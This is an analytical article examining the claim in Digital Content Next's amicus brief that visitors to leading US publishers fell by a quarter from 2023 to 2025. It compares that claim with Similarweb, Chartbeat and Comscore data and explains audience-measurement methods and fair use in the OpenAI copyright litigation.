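# The publisher traffic decline figures given to the court in the OpenAI copyright litigation

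## The lawsuit, the brief and the fair use question

*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* is a group of US lawsuits in which news publishers and book authors accuse OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its partner Microsoft of copying their work without permission to build AI products. Judge Sidney Stein of the federal district court in Manhattan presides over them. In October 2026 Digital Content Next (DCN), a trade association of US online publishers, filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs. DCN told Stein that unique visitors to leading US online publishers fell by a quarter between 2023 and 2025, and that advertising and overall revenue had started to decline.

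Those figures are relevant to the defendants' main defense, fair use, which depends partly on whether the copying harms the market for the copied work. But DCN is not neutral in this dispute, and a drop in visitors isn't enough by itself to establish who caused it.

### How the cases reached one judge

The Authors Guild, an advocacy organization for writers, sued OpenAI in September 2023, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, according to the case history in Hendrix (2026), *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. By early 2025 there were twelve suits, eight in New York and four in northern California.

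OpenAI asked the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, a body of federal judges, to combine the suits in California. The panel can create a multidistrict litigation, or MDL, in which one judge handles the pretrial work for related cases from different districts. Microsoft was willing to have the cases in either California or New York. Nearly all the plaintiffs opposed combining them, partly because their complaints differ. The book authors object to the use of their books as training material, while the news publishers also object to the products' output. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2025), dated April 3, combined the cases before Stein in New York. The panel reasoned that every case would need the same long inquiry into how the defendants trained their models, and that Stein already had six of the eight New York cases. The MDL's docket number is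 25-md-3143.

Ziff Davis, a digital media company, sued three weeks later and joined the group. That makes five news plaintiffs, and they are quite different businesses. The advertising trade site PPC Land lists their titles:

- The New York Times.
- The Daily News group, which publishes the New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune, the Denver Post and five other papers.
- Ziff Davis, whose more than 45 properties include CNET, PCMag, IGN and Everyday Health.
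- The Center for Investigative Reporting, which runs Mother Jones and Reveal.
- The Intercept.

Together they assert rights in more than 10.8 million works, and The Times claims about six million of those. The book authors are suing as a proposed class, which Stein has not yet certified.

Stein has narrowed the cases, but the central copyright claims survive. In Stein (2025), *Opinion & Order*, the judge dismissed some of Ziff Davis's claims, including the claim that OpenAI broke the law against circumventing access controls when its crawlers ignored robots.txt, the file in which a website's owner asks bots to leave certain pages alone. Stein held that such a file is only a request. OpenAI's timeline of the case lists a further order dismissing claims in August 2026.

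### What the September motions ask for

On September 4, 2026, both sides moved for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial that a judge may grant when the parties have no genuine dispute about any fact that matters to the outcome. If ChatGPT's effect on readership matters to fair use and the evidence on it conflicts, the judge would usually send that question to trial instead of giving either side the ruling it asked for.

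In its brief in the news cases, *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), OpenAI asks Stein to hold that training its models on the publishers' articles was fair use. It asks for the same ruling on Browse, which lets ChatGPT look things up on the web. Failing that, it argues that the publishers gave implied permission for Browse's copying by not blocking it until later. It also asks the judge to reject a claim that it stripped copyright notices from the articles. Microsoft seeks judgment on everything The Times and the Daily News group allege against it.

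The news plaintiffs want nearly the opposite. According to PPC Land, they use their 92-page brief to seek a finding of liability for copying at five stages, starting with the acquisition of the articles, and a rejection of the fair use defense. They also want Stein to rule that damages run per article rather than per newspaper issue, which matters because 10.8 million articles are at issue. The book authors filed their own motion the same day.

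The publishers' motion asks for judgment against only Microsoft on "grounding" (their word for a chatbot's use of fetched web pages) and on the chatbots' answers. They say the same claims against OpenAI must wait until the court resolves a pending request for sanctions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July the publishers accused OpenAI of withholding evidence and asked the court to punish it. ChatGPT's use of live web pages is therefore before Stein only on OpenAI's motion, and the most the publishers have asked for on that question is a denial of the motion.

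On October 23 the news plaintiffs filed a 76-page opposition to summary judgment, arguing that neither training nor retrieval is fair use, according to *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), a summary by PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright cases.

The law professor Matthew Sag, who filed a brief supporting neither side, points out in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* that Stein's decision will be the first on AI training and fair use in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes New York. It will also be the first anywhere to address news publishers' claims. The Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), posted on November 24, reports that briefing in the authors' case is complete and that the court will schedule a hearing before it decides. By early December there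 was no news of a hearing date or a ruling.

### DCN's brief among the others

DCN's filing is an amicus ("friend of the court") brief, in which someone who is not a party to the case offers information or argument with the judge's permission. Dozens of outsiders asked for that permission between October 28 and 30.

The counts of these briefs differ slightly. Albanese (2026), in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, counted 52 by the October 30 deadline, with 26 for the plaintiffs, 18 for the defendants and eight neutral. Hendrix reports that Stein approved 56 on November 6. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, counts 29 of the 56 for the plaintiffs, 19 for the defendants and eight neutral. Neither Hendrix nor Kang explains the extra four, which may have arrived late or been missed in the first count. The difference does not affect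 DCN's figures. Kang, who writes for Authors Alliance, a group that filed against the plaintiffs' theory of harm, thinks the total is probably a record for a copyright case at trial level.

DCN was one voice among 29. The News/Media Alliance, America's Newspapers and ProPublica also backed the plaintiffs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, library associations, tech trade groups and the investment firm Khosla Ventures took the other side. In a separate statement in early September, the US Justice Department urged Stein to find that AI training is fair use.

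Digital Content Next (DCN) has a stake in the case through its members. On its home page, it calls itself the only trade association that exclusively serves "high-quality digital content companies" with direct relationships to consumers and marketers. Its *Current Members* page had 48 entries as of September 2026, though some companies appear more than once (NBCUniversal and Fox each have three). Members range from the Associated Press, the Financial Times and The Washington Post to Major League Baseball, WebMD and The Weather Company. The New York Times is the only one of the five news plaintiffs listed. Executives of member companies sit on the association's board.

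Only one of the five plaintiffs is a DCN member, but the other members also have much to gain. Publishers negotiate with AI companies over payment for their articles, and their bargaining position is much weaker if a court rules that the companies may take the articles for free. DCN had also taken a side before it filed. Four days after the September motions, its chief executive published a column, Kint (2026), *AI's promise does not justify using any means to build it*, which attacked the defendants' case as an attempt to justify the means by the ends.

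DCN's interest is open, and it is a reason to check how the group arrived at the visitor figures, though it doesn't make them wrong. The same caution applies to the economist OpenAI retained. In a similar dispute in October, Judge Stein struck from the record a study suggesting that AI-generated books were displacing human-written ones, after OpenAI argued that its author had not disclosed a funding conflict. OpenAI says the plaintiffs' own lawyers paid for the work. The author denies any conflict, Albanese notes, but the plaintiffs did not oppose the motion to strike.

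### Fair use, and why readers count

US copyright law allows some copying without the owner's permission if the use is fair. A judge decides by weighing four factors:

- The purpose and character of the use, including whether the copier makes something with a new purpose out of the work (a "transformative" use) and whether the use is commercial.
- The nature of the copied work, with more freedom to copy from factual writing than from fiction.
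- How much of the work the copier took, in relation to what the purpose required.
- The effect of the use on the market for the work, or on its value.

Readership bears on the fourth factor because publishers' revenue depends on people opening articles. Ziff Davis relies on advertising, The Times on subscriptions, and The Intercept partly on contributions from members. If people get from ChatGPT what they would otherwise have opened an article to find, the market for that article shrinks. The Times alleges in its complaint that OpenAI's conduct has reduced traffic to the newspaper's site. OpenAI answers that its expert economist looked for such an effect on the news plaintiffs and found none. It also argues that, because nobody owns facts, copyright law does not recognize the loss of a reader who got a fact from ChatGPT instead.

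The plaintiffs plead market dilution as well as lost visitors. Under this theory, AI output can hurt a work's market by flooding it with competing material, even if none of that material copies the work's expression. At least 44 of the 56 amicus briefs discuss market dilution, according to a count that Kang cites.

### Training, retrieval and Google's summaries

People who say AI is taking readers from publishers may mean any of three technologies, only two of which are at issue in this case.

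A model is trained before anyone uses it. The developer feeds it enormous quantities of text, has it predict words, and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to bring the predictions closer to the real text. (The judicial panel, relying on the parties, put the number of parameters in OpenAI's GPT-4 at roughly 1.76 trillion.) The finished model can answer questions using what it learned in training, but it has no information about events after its training data ends. Much of the news material in dispute is also old. By OpenAI's count, over 95 percent of the works The Times is suing over were published before November 2015, and two-thirds before 1981. Training alone is therefore unlikely to draw readers away from the day's news. It more plausibly threatens pages that stay useful for years, such as Ziff Davis's health guides.

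Retrieval happens when a user asks a question. OpenAI added Browse to ChatGPT in early 2023 to let the chatbot search the web and answer from some of the pages it found, with links to the sources. The plaintiffs call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Because RAG uses current pages, it can compete with publishers for today's readers in a way that a model trained on an archive can't, though the links may also send some readers to the publishers' sites.

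A court could well treat training and retrieval differently. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, argued in its neutral brief that training the models behind ChatGPT was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely is not (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). If Stein agreed, evidence of traffic lost to retrieval would matter much more than evidence of traffic lost to "AI" in general.

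AI summaries are the answers that a search engine writes and places on its own results page, such as Google's AI Overviews. A searcher who is satisfied with the summary may never click through to a publisher. But Google is not a defendant. The suits in the MDL target OpenAI's various corporate entities and Microsoft, so visits that publishers lost to Google's summaries are not visits that OpenAI or Microsoft took. (The fourth factor does ask what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread, so a plaintiff could try to bring Google in by that route. It would first have to show that the conduct is alike.)

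In August 2025, DCN published an article by its chief executive, Jason Kint, headlined "Facts: Google's push to AI hurts publisher traffic". Fourteen months later, it cited a traffic decline to a judge in a case against OpenAI and Microsoft. Google and the defendants could both have drawn readers away. But a total for lost visitors includes any that Google took, and those have to be subtracted before the total can measure the defendants' effect.

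## What the visitor and revenue figures measure

DCN reported that unique visitors fell by a quarter. A unique visitor is a person or device that the measuring company counts once per period, usually a month, however often they return. Anyone dividing the lost visitors between Google, OpenAI and other causes first needs to know this.

### Details missing from the public accounts

Public accounts of DCN's brief leave out most of what a reader would need to check the figure. Hendrix, for example, gives no traffic numbers. The missing details are:

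- Who measured the audiences.
- Which publishers are on the list, and how DCN chose them.
- Which months of 2023 and 2025 DCN compared.
- Whether the figure is a total, an average across sites, or combined reach, meaning the number of different people who visit at least one site in the group.

Any of these, including the choice of publishers, could change the result a lot. If DCN listed the leading sites of 2023 and followed them for two years, some were probably on the list because they had an unusually good 2023. Their audiences would tend to fall afterwards even if Americans read as much online as before. If DCN drew up a new list each year, the sites whose audiences fell most would drop off it, and the overall fall would look too small.

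Averages can also mislead. Suppose one site keeps its 90 million visitors while another falls from 10 million to 5 million. The total falls by 5 percent, but the average of the two sites' percentage changes is a fall of 25 percent.

The choice of years doesn't seem to favor DCN. News traffic rises sharply in presidential election years, and *Link economy breaks* (Fischer, 2026) puts the recent peak in 2024, based on Similarweb data, which counts visits rather than visitors. Starting from 2024 would have made the decline look larger. The choice of months could still matter, because a war or a big storm can increase a single month's audience.

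A visitor figure can be stated properly in a few words. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2020) started with every site that had at least 10 million average monthly unique visitors in the fourth quarter of 2019, according to the measurement company Comscore, and then set out the rules for picking news outlets from that group. Readers can see how the outlets were chosen, even if they disagree with the selection.

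DCN has given such details before. Kint (2025) reported in *Facts* that referrals (visits that begin with a click on a link elsewhere) from Google Search to DCN's members were down by a median of 10 percent from a year earlier, over eight weeks. That survey counted clicks from one search engine over those eight weeks, whereas the claim in the October 2026 brief is about visitors from all sources over two years. Readers could easily mistake the survey for the source of that claim because the trade publication Digiday covered the survey under a headline about a 25 percent drop.

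*DCN InContext* (2026), the association's October 8 newsletter, also discussed clicks. In it, editorial director Michelle Manafy wrote that AI answers consistently reduce clicks to publishers. Even if this is right, we can't tell from it how many visitors the publishers lost, since someone who stops clicking on search results may still visit the same site through its app.

### How companies count visitors

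A website's server records requests from browsers and apps, so a measuring company has to estimate how many people visited. There are two main ways to do this.

One way a measurement company can estimate a site's visitors is to recruit a panel of people who agree to let it track what they open. The company weights the panel to resemble the online population, so if 2 percent of the panel opens a site in March, it estimates that 2 percent of that population did. With 270 million Americans online, that would make 5.4 million visitors. A big advantage of this method is that the panel's members are real people. But the estimate for a small site may depend on a handful of them, so it can vary a lot from month to month. Panels also tend to miss reading at work, because many employers don't let staff install tracking software.

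The other way is for the publisher to put a tag, a short piece of code, on every page. The tag reports each page view to the measuring company and usually stores a cookie (a small file with an identifying number) in the reader's browser so that the company can recognize the browser next time. Tags cover far more reading than a panel does, but they count browsers rather than people. Someone who reads the same newspaper on a phone, a laptop and a tablet is counted as three visitors, and as four after deleting the laptop's cookies and visiting again. A couple who share a computer are counted as one. Some privacy software blocks the tag, so readers who use it aren't counted.

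These problems got worse as people acquired more devices. MediaPost reported that Insider Inc., the publisher of Business Insider, gave this as its reason for adopting a Nielsen product that measures audiences across screens. Unique visitors had been a useful measure when most people read the site on a desktop computer.

Measuring companies try to count each person once, even if that person uses several devices. Comscore's *Measure your digital audiences across all content types* advertises an "unduplicated view" of an audience across desktops, smartphones and tablets. According to the research firm eMarketer, Comscore uses statistical techniques and machine learning to eliminate duplicate audiences, work out who owns each device, and credit activity on several devices to one person. The final count therefore comes partly from a model, and it can change when Comscore changes the model, even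 if readers' behavior stays the same.

Pew Research Center's *Top Digital-Native News Entities*, which uses Comscore data for January 2015, shows how much adding desktop and mobile visitors together can overstate a site's audience. The Huffington Post had 44.2 million desktop visitors and 67.1 million mobile visitors, which add up to 111.3 million. The unduplicated total was 100 million, because Comscore estimated that about 11 million people used both. For CNET, now a Ziff Davis site, the overlap was about two million out of 30 million.

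Much bigger differences come from deciding whom to count. Comscore (2015) put the internet company AOL's audience in March of that year at 396.4 million people, nearly three times the number it had originally reported. The original number covered only desktop visitors in the United States. Comscore added the other 256 million by including mobile devices and other countries.

A two-year comparison is reliable only if the measurement company counts the same things in the same way at the start and end of the period. Pew Research Center (2021) checked unusual shifts in news sites' audiences with Comscore's analysts and warned readers that some earlier years' figures were not directly comparable with the newer ones. The published accounts don't establish whether whoever produced DCN's figure did the same checks.

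Bots are a further source of error, which DCN itself has raised in court. In April 2026 it filed a brief supporting Amazon against Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop for a user. Amazon says Comet identifies itself to websites exactly as Google's Chrome browser does, so its automated visits look human. DCN argued that such disguised agents make it impossible for publishers to measure their human audience accurately (PPC Land, 2026). PPC Land also cites figures from DoubleVerify, a company that checks ad traffic for fraud, showing that visits from bots, scrapers and crawlers rose 86 percent in the second half of 2024 compared with a year earlier.

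Bots could bias DCN's October figure in either direction. If the 2025 count included more bots than the 2023 count, human readership fell by more than a quarter. If the measuring company got better at filtering out bots between those years, part of the measured decline came from removing them from the count.

### Visitors, visits and combined reach

Suppose 100 people each visit four news sites in a month, and two years later the same 100 people each visit three. The sum of the sites' audiences falls by a quarter, from 400 to 300, but their combined reach is still 100 people because everyone still visits at least one of the sites.

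Both counts are correct, but the summed one is probably closer to what publishers care about. Each site sells its own ads and subscriptions, so it loses a reader's business whether that reader moves to a competitor or gives up news. However, a one-quarter fall in the summed count does not mean that a quarter of the audience has abandoned professional publishers.

Publishers' combined visitor figures have included duplicates before. The Local Media Consortium, a group of US local media companies that offers advertisers its members' combined audience, used to add up the visitors each site claimed. Its executive director, Rusty Coats, told Poynter (2016) that the totals were implausible and included a lot of duplication. Comscore then counted the group as a single entity and found a little over 133 million visitors in one month, still making it the seventh most visited entity Comscore tracked.

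Neither count measures how much people read. The table shows three ways the habits of those 100 people could change, assuming they start out reading the same amount on each of the four sites.

| What readers do | Combined reach | Summed site audiences | Pages read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone drops one of the four sites | No change | Down 25% | Down 25% |
| A quarter of the people drop all four sites | Down 25% | Down 25% | Down 25% |
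| Everyone keeps all four sites but reads half as much | No change | No change | Down 50% |

Some visitors read much more than others, so a site's visitor count and the amount people read can fall by very different percentages. Piano, which sells analytics and subscription software to publishers, sorts visitors by how much they use a site. A "one-off" visitor views one page on one day of the month, while a "moderately engaged" visitor views two to four pages over two or three days. A hypothetical site with 700 one-off visitors and 300 regulars who each read ten pages would have 3,700 page views a month. If it lost 250 of the one-off visitors, it would lose a quarter of its visitors but only about 7 percent of its page views. If it lost 75 regulars instead, it would lose 7.5 percent of its visitors and about a fifth of its page views.

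One-off visits seem the easiest for AI to replace. An AI answer can substitute for a page that someone opens once to check the boiling point of milk more easily than for a favorite columnist. So if AI did cause much of DCN's decline, the loss of reading, and of the revenue that comes with it, may well be smaller than a quarter. How much smaller depends on which visitors left, and a visitor count doesn't measure that.

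People in the industry often confuse sessions with unique visitors. Digiday reported that the magazine publisher People Inc. had lost 22 percent of its "core sessions" in a year, and explained sessions as unique visitors. A session is normally a visit, and one visitor can make dozens. Without the definition behind the figure, it's hard to know whether People Inc. lost 22 percent of its visits or of its visitors.

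Readers can also infer little about any particular publisher from an overall fall. Fox News (2026), which belongs to a DCN member, announced a record average of 143 million unique visitors for 2025, according to Comscore. If Fox was on DCN's list, other publishers must have lost more than a quarter to produce the overall fall. In September, Kint objected to similar averaging by OpenAI, which had cited growth in The Times's traffic as evidence that it did no harm. Kint answered that growth across a whole company can't show what one use of one work did to that work's market. That reasoning seems right to me, and it applies at least as strongly to a decline across a whole industry.

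### A test against DCN's own reach figure

DCN has published a number that allows a rough check. In the April brief for Amazon, according to PPC Land, it put its members' combined audience, with duplicates removed, at 259 million unique visitors, or 95 percent of the US online population.

If 259 million people are 95 percent of the online population, that population is about 273 million. If the members reached 259 million people after losing a quarter of their combined reach, they would have started with 259 ÷ 0.75, or about 345 million, which is 72 million more than the entire online population. So if the April figure was current, DCN's October claim must be about something other than its members' combined reach.

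The April figure was not current. Digital Content Next's *About DCN* gives the same 259 million and 95 percent, and cites Comscore data for December 2022 in a footnote. That is just before the period in the October claim, so 259 million could be the starting point for the decline but not the end point. A 25 percent decline from 259 million is arithmetically possible and would leave about 194 million people, or 71 percent of the same online population.

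A fall that large in combined reach is still hard to believe, because about 65 million people would have to stop visiting every one of DCN's members. The members include The Weather Company, and a person who checks a single forecast there is counted for the month. It's much easier to imagine those 65 million people visiting fewer of the sites than before, as in the example of the 100 readers.

The one-quarter fall that DCN reports is therefore more likely to be in summed or average site audiences than in combined reach. The main reason for doubt is that "leading US online publishers" may be a different group from DCN's members. If the list has only five or six sites, a reader could easily stop visiting all of them, which would make a large fall in combined reach plausible again.

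### How visitors become revenue

A publisher's income from ads on its pages is the product of several numbers:

Ad revenue = visitors × visits per visitor × pages per visit × ads per page × price per thousand ads ÷ 1,000

If a site has a million visitors a month who each make two visits and open two pages per visit, it gets 4 million page views. With five ads on each page, it shows 20 million ads, and at $5 per thousand it earns $100,000. If it loses a quarter of its visitors and nothing else changes, it earns $75,000. To get back to $100,000, it would have to raise its price by a third, to about $6.67 per thousand, or show more ads on each page. If the lost visitors mostly read one page each, revenue would fall by well under a quarter.

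Recent data from Ozone, an advertising company that supplies software to publishers such as the Guardian and The Wall Street Journal, show how much ad prices can affect revenue. Digiday reported that requests for ads on these publishers' sites fell by 32 to 37 percent in the US between April and June 2026, compared with a year earlier, and by 39 to 41 percent in the UK. Over the first half of the year, spending on the publishers' automated ad sales fell by 44 percent in the US but only 14.3 percent in the UK, where the loss was smaller because prices rose.

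Digiday attributes the worse American result to a smaller rise in prices. But if spending fell by more than the number of requests did, advertisers were spending less per request than the year before. The request figures cover only the second quarter, so a very bad first quarter could also explain the larger fall in spending. In either case, nobody could have calculated the fall in revenue from the fall in volume alone.

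When advertisers spend more, a publisher may also get a better price for the ads on its pages, so its revenue can hold up for a while even as it loses readers. IAB (2025), the trade body for online advertising, found that US internet ad revenue grew by about 15 percent in 2024 and reached $73.7 billion in the fourth quarter. Much of that money goes to search engines and social networks, so the total doesn't measure how publishers did.

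When traffic drops, subscription revenue falls more slowly than ad revenue. A one-year subscription bought in January counts toward revenue until the next January, even if the reader loses interest in March. One-off visitors rarely subscribe, so losing them has little effect on subscription revenue at first. The effect grows later, because the site has fewer new visitors to convert into subscribers. Piano found that its clients' search traffic and subscription revenue fell by different amounts in 2025, and it attributes the difference to how engaged the search visitors were.

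Some revenue hardly depends on visitors. While People Inc.'s sessions were falling, its ad revenue stayed flat, and its revenue from sources such as events, sponsorships and licensing grew by 16 percent. Licensing complicates DCN's claim because some of the money comes from AI companies, so a publisher's total revenue can hide losses that AI products cause. News Corp, a DCN member, signed a deal with Meta in March 2026 that is reportedly worth up to $50 million a year.

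Ad revenue and total revenue can move in opposite directions. In the UK, the Association of Online Publishers (AOP) and the accounting firm Deloitte found that publishers' total digital revenue fell by 4.55 percent in the first quarter of 2026. *'First tremors' of AI earthquake showing in digital revenue hit* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that display advertising was nonetheless the biggest area of growth. AOP's managing director, Richard Reeves, saw the overall fall as an early sign of AI's impact but said AI was not the only cause. DCN says that both ad revenue and total revenue have started to decline in the US, and it would need separate figures to support each claim.

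A decline in revenue would be a real change for the industry. A PwC study commissioned by Google found that news publishers' digital revenue worldwide grew by an average of 7.5 percent a year from 2012 to 2022. Revenue could plausibly start falling a year or two after visitor numbers do, because contracts, annual subscriptions and rising ad prices would delay the effect. But "started to decline" could describe a drop of 1 percent or 20 percent, or an ordinary dip after 2024, when a presidential election brought publishers extra readers and advertising.

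## Other counts of publisher traffic and revenue

Outsiders can't check DCN's figure directly, but they can compare it with other companies' counts for the same years. Most of these counts show that publishers have lost traffic, but the size of the loss varies. The largest losses come from comparisons that start during the pandemic or in 2024, an unusually busy year for news. Visits also fell in places where Google's AI summaries would have little direct effect.

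### The 2024 peak

Similarweb's series for Axios covers roughly 100 of the top US news sites. In the September newsletter, Fischer reported that visits to these sites fell to 47.6 million in July 2026, from peaks above 70 million in 2024. In the chart above the text, the 47.6 million figure is for August and the peak is about 68 million, in November 2024. The fall is 30 percent by the chart and at least 32 percent by the text, so the mismatch makes little difference.

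It's less clear what the 47.6 million counts. It can't be a monthly total for 100 sites, because The New York Times alone had 406.3 million visits in July 2026, according to *Traffic to 10 biggest US news websites down a third* (Tobitt, 2026), an analysis for the trade publication Press Gazette that also uses Similarweb data. A daily total doesn't fit either, because the 50 biggest sites together had 3.1 billion visits that month, or about 100 million a day.

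The 47.6 million is probably a monthly average per site. A second chart in the newsletter also suggests this. It shows just over 150,000 referrals a month from AI chatbots, but The Times alone got about 0.2 percent of its visits from them, or some 800,000. Even as an average, 47.6 million looks high compared with Press Gazette's numbers, so the two lists of sites probably differ.

The more important problem is that both falls are measured from 2024, an election year. In July alone, a gunman wounded Donald Trump and Joe Biden left the race. DCN compared 2023 with 2025, so a fair check has to compare the same years. Tobitt gives the changes over one, two and three years to July 2026, so visits in July 2025 can be worked out for the 20 biggest sites. In the table, visits in July 2023 equal 100.

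| Sites, by rank in July 2026 | July 2023 | July 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten biggest | 100 | 121 | 96 | 82 |
| 11th to 20th | 100 | 125 | 93 | 80 |
| All of the top 50 | 100 | 123 | not available | 78 |

In July 2025, the ten biggest sites had about 4 percent fewer visits than in July 2023, and the next ten had about 7 percent fewer. Compared with July 2024, their visits were down 20 and 26 percent, respectively. In the table, visits to the top 50 were nearly a quarter below their 2023 level in July 2026, a year after the period DCN described.

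DCN counted visitors rather than visits, so both results could be right. But if the same sites lost a quarter of their visitors and only 4 percent of their visits, visits per visitor must have risen by almost 30 percent. Some increase is likely, because people who visit once a month are the easiest to lose, but an increase that large in two years would be surprising.

However, Press Gazette's numbers probably understate the decline. As Tobitt notes, the analysis covers the 50 biggest sites in July 2026, so it may omit sites that were big in 2023 and then collapsed. The top ten includes Substack, a newsletter platform whose visits rose 179 percent in three years, and conventional publishers alone would have done worse. DCN's list may also include sites that don't publish news. Similarweb's data therefore neither support nor refute the one-quarter figure.

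The decline has continued since the summer. Traffic fell in September at 90 percent of the sites in Press Gazette's *Top 50 US news websites* (2026).

### Direct visits fell as well

According to Fischer, direct traffic to the top US news sites has fallen 25 percent since 2023. Direct traffic consists of visits in which a reader types a site's address or opens a bookmark. These readers don't see an AI summary on the way, so AI summaries could have caused the decline only indirectly, if at all.

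Search visits to Press Gazette's 50 sites fell roughly in line with visits from other sources. Organic search (clicks on unpaid search results) supplied an average of 31 percent of the sites' traffic in July 2023 and 30 percent in July 2026. If a site with 100 visits, 31 of them from search, had lost 22 search visits and no others, search would have supplied only 9 of its remaining 78 visits, or 12 percent.

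AI could still have reduced direct visits. People who never find a site through search don't form a habit of returning to it. Others may ask ChatGPT about the news instead of opening a newspaper's site, and that possibility matters more to this case than anything Google does.

However, the timing of the decline does not fit the ChatGPT explanation well. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) studied 30 newspaper sites, using an algorithm that finds the dates on which a series shifts to a new level. The paper found that total visits dropped in early 2023 and stayed lower. ChatGPT was then a few months old and only beginning to get access to the web, so it was a poor substitute for a news site. Before May 2024, direct traffic declined moderately while referrals from search held steady. Both fell after Google introduced AI Overviews that month and changed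 its rankings in August.

*Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing* (Clarkson-Bennett, 2026), an article in the trade publication Search Engine Journal, also dates the problem to before AI summaries. It argues that direct visits and searches for publishers by name have been collapsing for some time, and that AI is not the root cause.

Paid search is one of the few sources of publisher traffic that grew. Fischer reports that visits from ads publishers buy on Google's results pages have risen 160 percent since 2023. PPC Land (2026), relaying an Adweek report on Similarweb data, gives a similar increase of 148 percent over three years for the hundred largest media publishers. In July 2026 those publishers spent an estimated $113 million to get 23.7 million visits, or about $4.77 each. Forbes spent $72.2 million of that total.

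That many visits is less than 1 percent of what the top 50 news sites receive, so buying traffic doesn't hide much of the overall decline. It does make the remaining traffic more expensive. A publisher that replaces free visits with visits at nearly $5 apiece can report steady traffic and steady revenue while its profit shrinks. (One consultant told Adweek that the ads can pay for themselves, because publishers aim them at searches by people who are about to buy something.)

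### Chartbeat and Comscore

Chartbeat sells analytics software to publishers and records page views on its clients' sites. Its *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) reports that average weekly page views across the company's network fell from 7.64 billion in 2024 to 7.19 billion in 2025, or about 6 percent. The company considers this decline normal after a year with so many elections.

Chartbeat also found that search was the only major source of traffic to fall, while direct traffic was stable. That contradicts Similarweb's figures, and differences in how direct traffic is defined don't explain why. When a visit from an email, app or message carries no record of where it began, Chartbeat counts it as "dark social", a separate category that grew from about 7 to 10 percent of traffic. Many other tools would count those visits as direct, which should have made Similarweb's direct traffic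 look stronger than Chartbeat's.

The more likely reason is that the two companies measured different sites. Similarweb's 100 are leading news sites in the US, while Chartbeat's clients include thousands of sites of all sizes in more than 70 countries. A decline concentrated in the US would look smaller in Chartbeat's global total. Chartbeat has the advantage of recording page loads rather than estimating them, but its total depends on who its clients are. Page views can also fall only slightly when one-off visitors leave.

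Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports Chartbeat data showing that, over two years, search referrals fell 60 percent at sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, 47 percent at medium-sized sites and 22 percent at sites with more than 100,000. The "leading" publishers in DCN's claim presumably belong to the last group, so the figures for small sites don't apply to them.

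Comscore estimates numbers of people, so its counts are the most similar to DCN's. The Desk (2026), a news site covering the media business, reported Comscore's results for the second quarter of 2026. CNN averaged 62 million unique visitors, down 32 percent from a year earlier, and its page views fell 46 percent. According to a Fox press release that Webull (2026) reposted, time spent fell 14 percent at The New York Times, 20 percent at NBC News and 4 percent at CBS News. Most of these losses came after DCN's period ended. Fox News reported that from 2024 to 2025, The Times's page views fell only 6 percent, while Fox's own rose 7 percent.

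Fox's figures also show how a change in method can obscure a change in traffic. The Desk reports that Fox had 178 million unique visitors in the second quarter of 2026, up 29 percent, which implies about 138 million a year earlier. But The Desk's *Comscore* (2025) put the figure at 92.4 million for July 2025. Fox is unlikely to have lost a third of its audience between June and July, so the counting method probably changed.

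A footnote in a press release from Fox News (2026) suggests a better explanation. Fox, CBS News, NBC News, ABC News and The Washington Post have chosen to let Comscore include their social media audiences in their unique visitors, but CNN and The Times have not. Fox's record average for 2025 therefore probably includes many people who never opened a page on its site. If the count behind DCN's figure added social audiences for some publishers between 2023 and 2025, readership of the sites themselves fell by more than a quarter.

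The decline closest to DCN's is among newspapers. The Medill Local News Initiative, a research program at Northwestern University, found from Comscore data that traffic to 100 of the largest US newspapers had dropped by more than 45 percent in four years. At a steady rate, that is about 26 percent every two years. *Digital startups are a bright spot* (Kennedy, 2025) notes that only 11 of the papers grew.

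But the fall was probably not steady. Fortune (2025) attributes part of it to starting numbers inflated by people looking for information about the pandemic. The four-year period also began more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Medill's report says only that the drop "has coincided with" changes such as AI in search engines, and much of the drop may have come before them.

### Referrals from Google

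The strongest evidence in these counts that AI summaries hurt publishers is the loss of clicks from Google. The Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026) used Chartbeat data for 797 US sites and found that referrals from Google search fell 38 percent between November 2024 and November 2025. The institute said it was unclear how much of the drop was due to AI Overviews.

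The US presidential election was in November 2024, so that month is again a misleading starting point. Using the same data, Tobitt (2026) reported in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* that US search referrals were down only 22 percent since May 2023. For both numbers to be right, referrals in November 2024 must have been about 26 percent higher than in May 2023, even though Google had been showing AI Overviews to all its US users for six months. Either the summaries reduced referrals only slightly at first, or election traffic more than offset the loss.

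If search supplied 31 percent of visits, as at Press Gazette's top sites, a 22 percent loss of search referrals would reduce total visits by about 7 percent (0.22 × 0.31). The percentage drop in unique visitors could be larger if those who left were mostly one-off visitors. But to lose a quarter of all visitors, publishers would probably also have had to lose many people who came by other routes.

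DCN's 2025 survey, in which members' Google referrals fell by a median of 10 percent, is consistent with these findings. Digiday's *Google AI Overviews linked to 25% drop in publisher referral traffic* (2025) reported that 19 of about 40 member companies took part, 12 in news and seven in other fields. The survey compared eight weeks in May and June with the same weeks of 2024. The median fall was 7 percent for the news companies and 14 percent for the others. Most of the declines were between 1 and 25 percent, and losses outnumbered gains two to one.

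Fewer than half the members answered the survey, and those with bad news to report had more reason to do so. The median gives a small company the same weight as a large one. DCN did not name the respondents, so nobody else can check their answers. AI Overviews reached all US users in mid-May 2024, so they were already on some results pages in the weeks DCN used as its baseline. The survey therefore measures the effect of another year of AI in search, along with everything else that changed in that year.

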